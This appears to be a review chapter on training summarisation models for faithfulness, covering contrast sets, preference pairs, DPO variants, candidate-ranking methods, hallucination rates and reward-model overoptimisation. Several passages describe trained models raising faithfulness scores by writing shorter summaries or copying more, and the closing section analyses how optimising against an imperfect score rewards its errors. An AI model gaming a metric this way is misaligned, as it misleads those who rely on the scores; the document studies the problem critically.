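Copying does not guarantee faithfulness either. In *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022), Zhang, Wan and Bansal examined the summaries that 16 extractive systems produced for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. One article reports that climbers leave trash on Mount Everest, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to collect it. One summary kept the "that's why" sentence but left out the one about trash, so "that" seemed to refer to the climbers' failure to reach the summit. Another summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", so they seemed to have died cleaning up, when they had died trying to climb the mountain.

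Four annotators, two of them authors of the paper, looked for five kinds of problem in the 1,600 summaries.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "that" or "he" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A connecting word or fragment creates a false link | 1.1% |
| A connecting word or fragment lacks its context | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

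At least one problem appeared in 30.3% of the summaries, but at most 5% were unfaithful in the strict sense, because only wrong referents and false links mean that the source fails to support the summary. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that about 30% and 42% of abstractive summaries of the same kind of article were unfaithful. By that comparison, copying protects against false statements fairly well, though it often leaves readers confused.

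The two systems that selected text to maximise ROUGE against the reference had the most problems, and the system that took the first three sentences had the fewest. Sentences from the middle of an article depend more on what came before them, so optimising relevance can cause errors even when every word comes from the source. Most metrics correlated weakly with the number of problems (0.11 for FactCC and 0.05 for DAE), though BERTScore against the source reached 0.37. Zhang and colleagues also checked 23 extractive summaries of PubMed papers and found two wrong referents and one false link, so the problem also occurs outside news.

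### What faithfulness calibration did to relevance

In their experiment on choosing contrast sets, Adams and colleagues measured both faithfulness and relevance after every training run. Calibrating for faithfulness slightly lowered relevance, by an average of 0.067 standard deviations (0.094 on clinical data, 0.085 on chemistry and 0.023 on biomedicine).

The loss of relevance depended on the candidates. On the chemistry dataset, hard sets produced the largest gain in faithfulness (0.215) and also the largest loss of relevance (−0.233). Across all three datasets, though, the nine strategies' average changes in faithfulness and relevance had a correlation of only about 0.1, so larger gains in faithfulness did not generally come with larger losses of relevance. Adams and colleagues describe the trend as inconclusive.

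Some of the loss may come from how relevance was measured. The positives included GPT-3 paraphrases that substantially rewrite the reference, while the negatives corrupt only selected phrases, so the negatives resemble the reference more closely. On chemistry, the paraphrases had a BERTScore of 0.94 against the reference and the negatives averaged 0.97. Training a model to prefer the paraphrases could move it away from the reference's wording and lower its relevance score, even if it covered the same points.

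Calibrating for relevance had little effect on faithfulness overall. The score rose by 0.104 on clinical data, fell by 0.040 on chemistry and hardly changed on biomedicine.

### Fewer errors or fewer statements

Adams and colleagues then had chemists compare three versions of PRIMERA: the fine-tuned model, the version with the highest relevance score on chemistry, and the version with the highest faithfulness score. The chemists read each paper, marked the errors in its three generated abstracts, and ranked the abstracts by relevance, with 1 as the best.

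| Version | All errors | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Relevance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 2.04 |
| Most relevant | 3.10 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.85 |
| Most faithful | 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 2.12 |

The most faithful version made 41% fewer errors per abstract than the fine-tuned one, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The rankings are much weaker evidence. The largest difference between two versions' average ranks in the table is 0.27, and if the annotators had ranked the 25 sets of abstracts at random, the difference between any two versions would have a standard deviation of about 0.28. The rankings are therefore too close to confirm an inverse relationship between faithfulness and relevance, although Adams and colleagues say the results confirm one.

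The sample size is also unclear, since the main text gives 25 papers and the appendix 50. An average over 25 papers should be a multiple of 0.04, and one over 50 a multiple of 0.02, so 1.67 and 1.85 fit neither sample size if each abstract received one count and one rank. Four of the paper's authors, all with doctorates in chemistry-related fields, annotated the abstracts. They saw them in random order, which limits the risk of bias, but a much shorter abstract might still have revealed which model wrote it.

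Length also makes the error counts harder to interpret. In the one example Adams and colleagues print, the abstract from the most faithful version has four sentences, while the other two have ten each. The annotators noted that its brevity limited the number of errors, but they ranked it least relevant because it described so little of the paper's contribution.

Errors per sentence would be a fairer measure, but Adams and colleagues do not report them. The most faithful version made 59% as many errors as the fine-tuned model, so its error rate was lower only if its abstracts were more than 59% as long. The printed example has 40% as many sentences and about half as many words. If it is typical, calibration did not lower the error rate. A simple control would be to cut the fine-tuned model's abstracts to the same length and recount their errors.

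The automatic scores suggest that the number of statements may not fully explain why shorter summaries score as more faithful. Adams and colleagues found a correlation of −0.75 between a summary's faithfulness score and its length. FactScore averages over sentences, so writing fewer sentences raises it only if the remaining ones score better. Sentences after the third did tend to score worse, and Adams later found that error rates also rose with length in hospital summaries. A calibrated model may therefore improve its score by leaving out later sentences, where it makes more mistakes, without writing any sentence more accurately.

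Length affected relevance differently. Before calibration, PRIMERA's clinical summaries averaged 119 tokens and the references 416. If tokens count as words, even a summary made entirely of words from the reference could reach a ROUGE-1 F1 of only

$$\frac{2\times119}{119+416}\approx0.44$$

Longer summaries could therefore raise the score considerably. When Adams and colleagues calibrated for relevance, the longest candidates worked better than the shortest on clinical data (0.255 against 0.181) but worse on biomedical data (0.017 against 0.033), where PRIMERA's summaries were already longer than the references.

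Calibrating for relevance on the shortest candidates also improved faithfulness by 0.106, the most of any of the 14 relevance strategies, while using the longest candidates improved it by only 0.009. The shortest sets raised relevance by 0.085, close to the average of 0.094, so choosing short candidates seems to raise the faithfulness score with little sacrifice in relevance. It is again unknown whether the summaries were more accurate sentence by sentence.

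### Copying and the sets meant to encourage it

PRIMERA copied more than the human-written references, even before calibration. On chemistry, its candidates had a density of 9.66, against 3.54 for the references, and a FactScore of 0.85, against 0.76. The densities were 12.90 against 5.78 on biomedicine, and 2.65 against 1.96 on clinical data. A model that scores above the references may simply be copying more, because all three parts of the faithfulness score tended to be higher for summaries that copied more. The table gives their correlations with density in the fine-tuned model's summaries.

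| Metric | Clinical | Chemical | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Calibrating for relevance increased copying further, probably because the candidates were extractive summaries generated by PRIMERA and LongT5 themselves. Average density rose from 9.2 to 11.4 on chemistry and rose less on the other datasets. Chemistry was also the dataset where relevance calibration lowered the faithfulness score, so more copying did not reliably raise that score.

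If the faithfulness score mainly measures copying, the sets with the most extractive positives and the least extractive negatives should have raised it more than the others, but their gain was only average (0.131 against 0.133). On average, they increased relevance by 0.017, while all the other faithfulness sets reduced it.

Adams and colleagues suggest that contrast sets with extractive positives and abstractive negatives are too easy. A model already assigns high probability to extractive text, so it learns little from preferring it. They recommend building negatives that copy heavily from the source but are still misleading, using the kinds of error that Zhang and colleagues describe.

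The sets may also have done little to encourage copying. On chemistry, the references and paraphrases had average densities of 3.54 and 3.06, and the different kinds of negatives ranged from 2.62 to 3.24. Even the positives copied only about a third as much as PRIMERA normally did, so training the model towards them could have reduced copying. The experiment does not show the effect of positives that are more extractive than the model's own summaries. Models trained more directly on a faithfulness metric can learn to copy.

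### Choosing sets on which both scores agree

If faithfulness and relevance pull in different directions, one remedy is to train only on candidates for which they agree. Adams and colleagues tried this with the relevance candidates and ranking loss. For every possible set of four, they compared the order by relevance with the order by faithfulness, and chose the set with the highest rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks, the correlation for four candidates without ties is

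$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{4(4^2-1)}=1-\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{10}$$

The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. If only the best two candidates change places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8. In a set with a correlation of 1, training the model to prefer the more relevant candidate never trains it to prefer the less faithful one.

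| | Average of 14 strategies: relevance | Faithfulness | Agreement sets: relevance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.211 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Chemical | 0.044 | −0.040 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| Biomedical | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Average | 0.094 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.151 |

Both scores rose on all three datasets. The mean of the two gains was 0.100, compared with 0.059 for the average strategy. (The paper gives 0.158 for the agreement sets on chemistry, but the mean of 0.040 and 0.104 is 0.072, and only that value fits the overall 0.100.) The advantage over the average strategy came entirely from faithfulness, while the gain in relevance was about half as large as usual. More than half of the extra gain in faithfulness came from the clinical data, where FactScore could not detect swapped names and numbers.

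The average strategy is also a weak baseline, because it includes strategies that worked badly. Random sets had a mean gain of 0.089, and sets of the shortest candidates had 0.096. With one training run per strategy, an advantage of 0.011 over the random sets or 0.004 over the shortest candidates is too small to establish that agreement between the metrics is what helped.

Choosing sets for agreement also leaves many of their other properties undecided. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, so even if the two metrics were unrelated, they would rank the candidates identically in about 200 of the 4,845 possible sets for each source. Those sets would vary in candidate length and margin size. Nor can agreement correct a bias that the metrics share. If both score a candidate higher because it copies more or because of its length, the set will look consistent and the model will learn that preference.

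## Preference pairs for large language models (2023–2026)

A preference pair is the smallest possible contrast set. It consists of two outputs for one source, one marked better than the other. Pairs became the usual form of calibration data from 2023, when researchers moved from summarisers such as BART to large language models, general-purpose systems that write summaries when prompted. The change was partly practical, because the processor has to hold intermediate results for only two texts instead of four or sixteen, and the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected were already pairs.

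### SLiC-HF

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF* ("HF" stands for human feedback), trained a summariser of Reddit posts on those comparisons. They kept SLiC's rank loss and a likelihood term. For a better summary $y^+$, a worse one $y^-$ and a target summary $y^*$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log p_\theta(y^+|x)+\log p_\theta(y^-|x)\big)-\lambda\log p_\theta(y^*|x)$$

The first part is the rank loss with a margin of $\delta$, and the second is the likelihood term.

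Zhao, Joshi and colleagues obtained preference pairs for SLiC-HF in two ways. They used the human comparisons directly, although other models had written the summaries. They also sampled summaries from their own fine-tuned model and ranked them with a second model trained on the human comparisons. Sampling takes more compute, but the pairs are closer to the summariser's own output. They report that SLiC-HF was competitive with reinforcement learning while being simpler and needing less compute.

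### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the objective that Stiennon and colleagues had used: maximise a reward $r$, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $p_0$. The best possible model for this objective has an exact formula:

$$p^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

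$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the formula can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference in reward between two outputs for the same source, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss:

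$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+|x)}{p_0(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-|x)}{p_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. Like BRIO and SLiC, it learns from the probabilities the model assigns to fixed texts, but unlike them, it measures those probabilities relative to the starting model's.

### One pair under two losses

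Suppose the better output now has a log-probability of −40, up from −41 in the starting model, and the worse one has stayed at −38. The better output has gained 1 on the worse one. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,[(-40+41)-(-38+38)]\big)=-\log\sigma(0.1)\approx0.64$$

It was 0.69 before training, so DPO has counted the progress. A ranking loss with a margin of 1 ignores the starting model and gives

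$$\max(0,\;1+40-38)=3$$

because the worse output is still likelier. This loss has also fallen, from 4, but it keeps pushing at full strength until the better output leads by 1, and then stops. DPO's push weakens gradually as the better output gains ground, whichever of the two is likelier.

The difference matters most when the starting model is badly wrong. If the worse output had started 30 ahead instead of 3, a relative gain of 22.5 would still reduce the DPO loss to 0.10, but the worse output would remain 7.5 ahead, or about 1,800 times as probable as the better one. In the original pair, the same gain would put the better output 19.5 ahead, far more than the ranking loss requires.

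### Wrong orderings and falling probabilities

DPO often leaves a model ranking the rejected output above the preferred one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the preference-trained models they tested gave the preferred output the higher probability less than 60% of the time on common datasets. They argue that DPO is poorly suited to correcting even mild ranking errors in the starting model. BRIO's 79.63% is not directly comparable, because it was measured on the best and worst of a set of candidates. A wrong ranking is harmless if the model would never generate either output.

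The preferred output can even become less probable. Suppose the better output's log-probability falls from −41 to −45 and the worse one's from −38 to −43. The better output has again gained 1 relative to the worse one, so the DPO loss is again 0.64 (and the ranking loss is again 3). In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO can lower the probability of preferred outputs, and observed this on common datasets, especially when the two outputs differed by only a few words.

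As with BRIO's ranking loss, the lost probability goes to texts outside the set. Including the starting model in the DPO loss does not prevent this, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. SLiC-HF's likelihood term directly counteracts this, at least for the target summary.

### Always preferring beam search

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, built preference pairs without human judgements or a metric. They summarised each source twice, once with beam search and once with random sampling, and always marked the beam search summary as better. Their method, MPO, relies on beam search being much more faithful than random sampling. Training on these pairs raised BART's AlignScore on XSum from 61.9 to 66.4.

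The rule fails when the two summaries have similar quality. BART's best and second-best beams average 61.9 and 61.5, so always choosing the best beam gives almost no information about which summary is more faithful. When Ye and colleagues applied the rule to such pairs, BART's score barely changed, to 62.0. When they applied it to pairs of beam search and greedy summaries, the score fell to 36.3.

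The fall is surprising, since greedy summaries score three points lower than beam-search summaries on average, so the rule should still be right slightly more often than wrong. DPO may have lowered the probability of both summaries, as in the cases Pal and colleagues describe. But the same kind of pairs caused no such fall when Ye and colleagues labelled them with metrics, so the labels must be at least part of the explanation.

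### Similar pairs on which the metrics agree

Ye and colleagues wanted pairs that differ in their facts but not in style or structure. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Generate two similar summaries of a source, either the two best beams or the best beam and the greedy output.
2. Score both with SummaC and with SBERTScore, which compares sentence vectors from the summary and the source.
3. For each metric, record only which summary scored higher.
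4. Discard the pair if the two metrics disagree.
5. Train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

Recording only the winner avoids having to weight two metrics with different scales. The filter removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Unrelated metrics would disagree on about half, so SummaC and SBERTScore agree more often than chance but are far from interchangeable.

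The table gives AlignScore for four models on XSum and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with their authors' summaries. BART and GPT-J started from versions fine-tuned on reference summaries, while the other two received only a prompt. The last is a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | XSum: before | MPO | Ye and colleagues | TL;DR: before | MPO | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
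| BART, 0.4 billion parameters | 61.9 | 62.0 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 59.7 | 53.5 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | 86.1 | 79.8 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 82.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 89.7 | 90.9 |

The comparison is unfair to MPO, because both methods trained on pairs of similar summaries and MPO works best on dissimilar ones. Ye and colleagues made the fairer comparison only for BART on XSum. When each pair combined a beam-search summary with a random sample, their metric labels gave 72.0 and MPO's labels gave 66.4, a much smaller gap than in the table.

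The agreement filter helped in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and pair type, and hurt in the other five. It helped most for BART on XSum, where it raised the score from 78.5 to 86.6. Four of the five combinations it hurt were on TL;DR, where BART and GPT-J scored above 93 without it.

Ye and colleagues did not use AlignScore in training, which makes their results more convincing than scores on the metrics they trained on would be. However, AlignScore is an entailment-based metric like SummaC, so the two may share weaknesses. Ye and colleagues had no human ratings. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to compare the overall quality of summaries of 500 sources from each dataset, and it rated the starting model's summaries better in seven of the eight comparisons. Its explanations suggest that this was because those summaries contained more detail, while the trained models had left out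 details they might have got wrong. Part of the gain may therefore come from making fewer statements, as in the chemistry abstracts of 2023.

Ye and colleagues print the DPO loss without the starting model, which is probably a notation error. If they trained with the loss as printed, they used a smooth ranking loss, which would correct wrong orderings more directly than DPO does.

### Injecting errors into references

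*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used references as the better summaries and corrupted them to make the worse ones, as CLIFF had done. The researchers replaced names and other entities with false ones, then used LLaMA-3.1 to paraphrase some sentences while adding unsupported details. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model. To measure faithfulness, they used GPT-4o to split each summary into single statements and judge what share of them the source supported.

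| Parameters | Before training | Fine-tuned on references | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO's advantage over fine-tuning shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 and then disappears. Even the initial advantage may have been small, because a second table in the paper gives the smallest fine-tuned model 0.75 instead of 0.73, which would halve the advantage. The DPO score also has a standard deviation of 0.04.

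Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO helps small models most, but a ceiling in the metric would produce the same pattern. When they applied the metric to 651 summaries in which human annotators had found no hallucination, the average was 0.97, so a model that scores 0.93 or 0.96 before DPO has little room to improve. Ye and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's starting score matters more than its size. GPT-J has twice as many parameters as their LLaMA model but started 26 points lower on XSum, and it gained 16.1 points while LLaMA gained 2.6.

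The severity of the corruption also seemed to matter, at least for the smallest model. Swapping entities alone gave a score of 0.71, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Adding unsupported details to a small part of the summary gave 0.77, but adding them to a large part gave 0.71. Lakara and colleagues suggest that with uncontrolled corruption the model learns to recognise the reference's style rather than its faithfulness. Given the standard deviation of 0.04, the order of these results is only suggestive.

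They also tried several ways of giving the model three worse summaries for each better one, and none beat using a single worse summary on faithfulness. But the extra summaries were also more heavily corrupted, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of worse summaries from the effect of how severely they were corrupted.

### When preferences reward something else

Preferences collected for general quality can make a model less accurate. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, using general prompts rather than summarisation. They use "hallucination" to mean a false statement about the world, not a statement unsupported by a source. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o-mini rated below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

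| Model | Before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute this to preference labels that reward fluent and confident answers even when they are false. Their remedy, F-DPO, uses a label for each response that marks it as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one factual, F-DPO swaps them. It also changes the loss. If $m$ is the expression in square brackets in the DPO loss, F-DPO uses

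$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the better response is factual and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 100. In the worked pair, with $m=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this raises the loss from 0.64 to 9.90 and roughly doubles the push on the model. The push also stays strong until the better response has gained close to 100 on the worse one, so F-DPO behaves almost like a ranking loss with a very wide margin.

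For Qwen2-7B, swapping labels alone lowered the hallucination rate from 23.8% to 17.6%, the new loss alone lowered it to 15.0%, and the two together lowered it to 8.2%. Chaduvula and colleagues write that F-DPO consistently improved on the untrained models, but Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more often after F-DPO than it did untrained. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the final ratings, so the models may have learned some of its particular judgements.

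Ye and colleagues found a similar effect in summarisation. Reinforcement learning on general human preferences lowered AlignScore on TL;DR for all three models they tested, from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 for LLaMA.

General preferences can still remove obvious faults. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to summarise recordings without first transcribing them. After learning to imitate GPT-4o, the model sometimes repeated itself, for example by listing the same television programme again and again. Ling and colleagues then sampled two summaries of each recording, had GPT-4.1 choose the better one, and applied DPO. Scores for overall quality, on a seven-point scale, rose from 6.05 to 6.36 on one set of meetings, from 5.75 to 6.26 on another, and from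 4.93 to 5.74 on recordings in seven other languages. GPT-4.1 also gave these scores, which combine hallucination with style, coherence and instruction-following, so they do not show how much faithfulness improved.

### Replacing the ranking signal

Some researchers kept BRIO's ranking loss and changed how they ordered the candidates. Lee, Goka and Ko (2025), in *BRIDO*, reasoned that a hallucinated detail will usually appear in only a minority of candidates. They therefore ranked each candidate by its similarity to the others. If $R$ is a ROUGE score, $N$ the number of candidates and $y^*$ the reference, the score of candidate $y_i$ is

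$$\frac{1}{N-1+\alpha}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_i,y_j)+\alpha R(y_i,y^*)\Big)$$

With $\alpha=0$ the reference has no influence, and with a very large $\alpha$ the method becomes BRIO. If 28 of 32 candidates report that deaths fell and four report that they rose, the four will tend to rank lower regardless of the reference. The assumption fails for systematic errors. A model that has learned to add a day of the week to most summaries will add one to most candidates, and those candidates will then tend to rank higher because they agree with each other.

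Lee and colleagues measured faithfulness with G-Eval, in which GPT-4 rates a summary's consistency with the source from 1 to 5, and with QAFactEval, which uses question answering.

| | XSum: G-Eval | QAFactEval | CNN/DailyMail: G-Eval | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.62 | 2.05 | 4.42 | 4.55 |
| BRIO | 3.68 | 1.96 | 4.45 | 4.07 |
| BRIDO | 3.80 | 2.03 | 4.55 | 4.39 |

BRIDO beat BRIO on both measures. It beat the starting models on only one, which Lee and colleagues attribute to QAFactEval's bias towards copied text. The table also compares BRIO with the model it started from on CNN/DailyMail, which the entailment comparison by Zablotskaia and colleagues did not do. BRIO again looks less faithful on one measure but not on the other.

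After further tuning, BRIDO reached 3.91 on XSum and 4.62 on CNN/DailyMail. The tuned versions gave the reference as much weight as all the other candidates combined. With the same settings, ranking by the reference alone reached 3.77 and 4.52, so about 40% of the final improvement over BRIO came from other settings rather than agreement between candidates. Lee and colleagues collected no human ratings.

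For GPTRank, described in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) prompted a GPT model to rank candidate summaries and briefly explain its ranking. They then used the rankings to train BART with BRIO's method. GPTRank's rankings depend heavily on the order in which the candidates are presented. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) used GPTRank to rank the same 1,000 sets of summaries five times. The rankings had a correlation of 0.78 when the candidates came in a fixed order and only 0.22 when the order was shuffled.

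SCURank uses the language model only to split each summary into short single facts. It groups facts with the same meaning across all the candidates, scores each fact by the size of its group, and divides a summary's total by the square root of its length. If a 25-token summary has facts from groups of five, four and three, its score is 12/5 = 2.4. A 49-token summary with the same facts plus one from a group of two ranks lower, with a score of 14/7 = 2.0. The order of the candidates does not affect the score, and repeated rankings had a correlation of 0.72.

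Wang and colleagues then trained BART on summaries from nine large language models, using different rankings. The table gives average ROUGE-1 against new human-written references for about 50 articles per dataset.

| Ranking | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood loss only) | 43.8 | 45.3 |
| ROUGE | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| GPTRank | 43.8 | 44.2 |
| SCURank | 44.8 | 45.4 |

SCURank did best, but it beat plain fine-tuning on the same models' summaries by only 1.0 point on one dataset and 0.1 on the other. The other two rankings did no better than plain fine-tuning, and on XSum they did worse. As Zhu and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5, the quality of the summaries a model learns to imitate can matter more than the method used to compare them. In a human evaluation of 30 articles from each dataset, annotators rated SCURank's summaries above GPTRank's, most clearly for completeness,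 but they did not compare either with plain fine-tuning.

SCURank does not check candidate summaries against the source, so a claim that several models invent will count as important, just as it would count as reliable in BRIDO. Both methods measure what the candidates have in common, which is only indirect evidence that the source supports it.

### Agreement and conflict with the 2023 findings

In the experiment on selecting contrast sets, hard negatives improved faithfulness most on average and easy ones least. Choi and colleagues' pairs are easy in this sense, because beam search selects probable text and its output is usually much likelier than a random sample. Ye and colleagues' pairs are hard because the two best beams have similar probabilities, and whenever the second-best beam scores higher on the metrics, the model is trained against the likelier summary. In their experiments, BART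 scored 86.6 on XSum with the two best beams and 72.0 with a beam and a random sample, which agrees with the 2023 finding.

The support is limited to one model and one dataset, since Ye and colleagues did not train the others on dissimilar pairs with metric labels. Making pairs as similar as possible also did not consistently help. For every model, the two best beams were more alike than the beam and greedy outputs, but they led to higher scores in only four of eight comparisons. As in 2023, pairs with similar wording also have similar likelihoods, so it is unclear which similarity helps.

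The results on metric margins are also compatible once we account for label noise. In 2023, wide margins worked better for relevance and narrow ones slightly better for faithfulness. Choi and colleagues' rule on similar pairs, which combined a narrow margin with an unreliable label, failed. Ye and colleagues kept the narrow margin but made the label more reliable by requiring two metrics to agree. Their filter ignores the size of the difference, so it keeps a pair even if both metrics favour the same summary by a tiny amount. Ye and colleagues do not report whether requiring a minimum difference would work better.

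TrueBrief's preference for light corruption fits the same pattern, although the 2023 clinical data had pointed slightly the other way. Pal and colleagues found that DPO is more likely to lower the probability of the preferred output when the two outputs are similar, which is a reason to avoid similar pairs, but Ye and colleagues got their best BART result on XSum with such pairs. Tracking the log-probabilities of both summaries during training would show whether that gain came despite a fall in the preferred summary's probability.

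The 2023 finding on diversity does not apply to preference pairs, because it concerned how similar the negatives in a set were to each other, and a pair has only one negative. BRIDO, GPTRank and SCURank change the order of the candidates but do not compare ways of selecting them, so they do not test hard negatives or margins either. F-DPO does not test them, and its fixed margin is a gap in log-probability, not in metric score.

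### How often recent models write unfaithful summaries

Published hallucination rates depend heavily on whether they count statements, sentences or whole summaries. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 0.96 in TrueBrief means GPT-4o found 4% of its statements unsupported. If a summary contains ten statements and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.96^{10}$, or about 34%. But the same check rejects about 3% of statements in summaries that human annotators found free of hallucinations, so much of the 4% may be false alarms.

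Human annotation of whole summaries gives a higher figure. Lakara and colleagues tested their metric on 836 summaries from RAGTruth, a collection of annotated outputs from GPT-4-generation and earlier models. Annotators had found a hallucination in 185 of them, or 22%.

In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) measured how faithfully larger models summarise long inputs. They used MiniCheck, an automatic checker, to test whether any of the source documents supported each summary sentence. For medical papers and sets of news articles, it rejected roughly 2% to 20% of the sentences written by models including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-70B, depending on the model and on which part of the input the sentence drew on. For collections of 100 documents totalling about 88,000 words, it rejected roughly 16% to 30% of the sentences written by GPT-4o,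 Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sentences about the middle of the input were often the least faithful.

These rates are uncertain because the checker is weak. On eight sets of human-annotated long summaries, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 63.3%, and the best version of a GPT-4o judge reached 64.1%, where guessing gives 50%. On the chemistry abstracts from Adams and colleagues' work, the two scored 59.7% and 63.4%. A checker that rejects one faithful sentence in ten would give a perfect summary a 10% error rate. The rates are also for models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro), so those for the leading models of late 2026 could be quite different.

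## What happens when a faithfulness score is pushed too far (2022–2026)

A weak checker can still improve a summariser, because its scores only have to be right more often than wrong. But training also rewards the summaries that the checker overrates. The harm depends on what kind of errors the checker makes and how far training moves the model.

### Why selecting on a score also selects its errors

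Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which a score $\hat X$ is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both follow bell curves, the expected quality of an output with score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

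Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 candidates then scores about 2.5 on average, but its expected quality is only 1.25, and the rest is error. The worst-scoring candidate's score is too low by the same amount, so a gap of 5.0 in score corresponds to a gap of 2.5 in quality. A wide metric margin is therefore good evidence of which candidate is better, but it overstates the difference in quality.

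Random error of this kind makes selection less effective but not harmful, because expected quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall only if the errors follow some other pattern. For example, if the metric greatly overrates a rare type of text, the highest scores go mostly to texts of that type. ROUGE made this kind of error when it gave a high score to broken sentences about the Bahrain Grand Prix.

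### How quality rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen human preference fall while a reward model's scores kept rising, but human judgements are too expensive to collect for many such experiments. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions and trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller, imperfect models and measured how the gold score changed.

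They describe the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If $R$ is the gain in gold score, the curves for best-of-$N$ selection and for reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the imperfect reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. Choosing the best of 16 would bring 79% of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using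 data from up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

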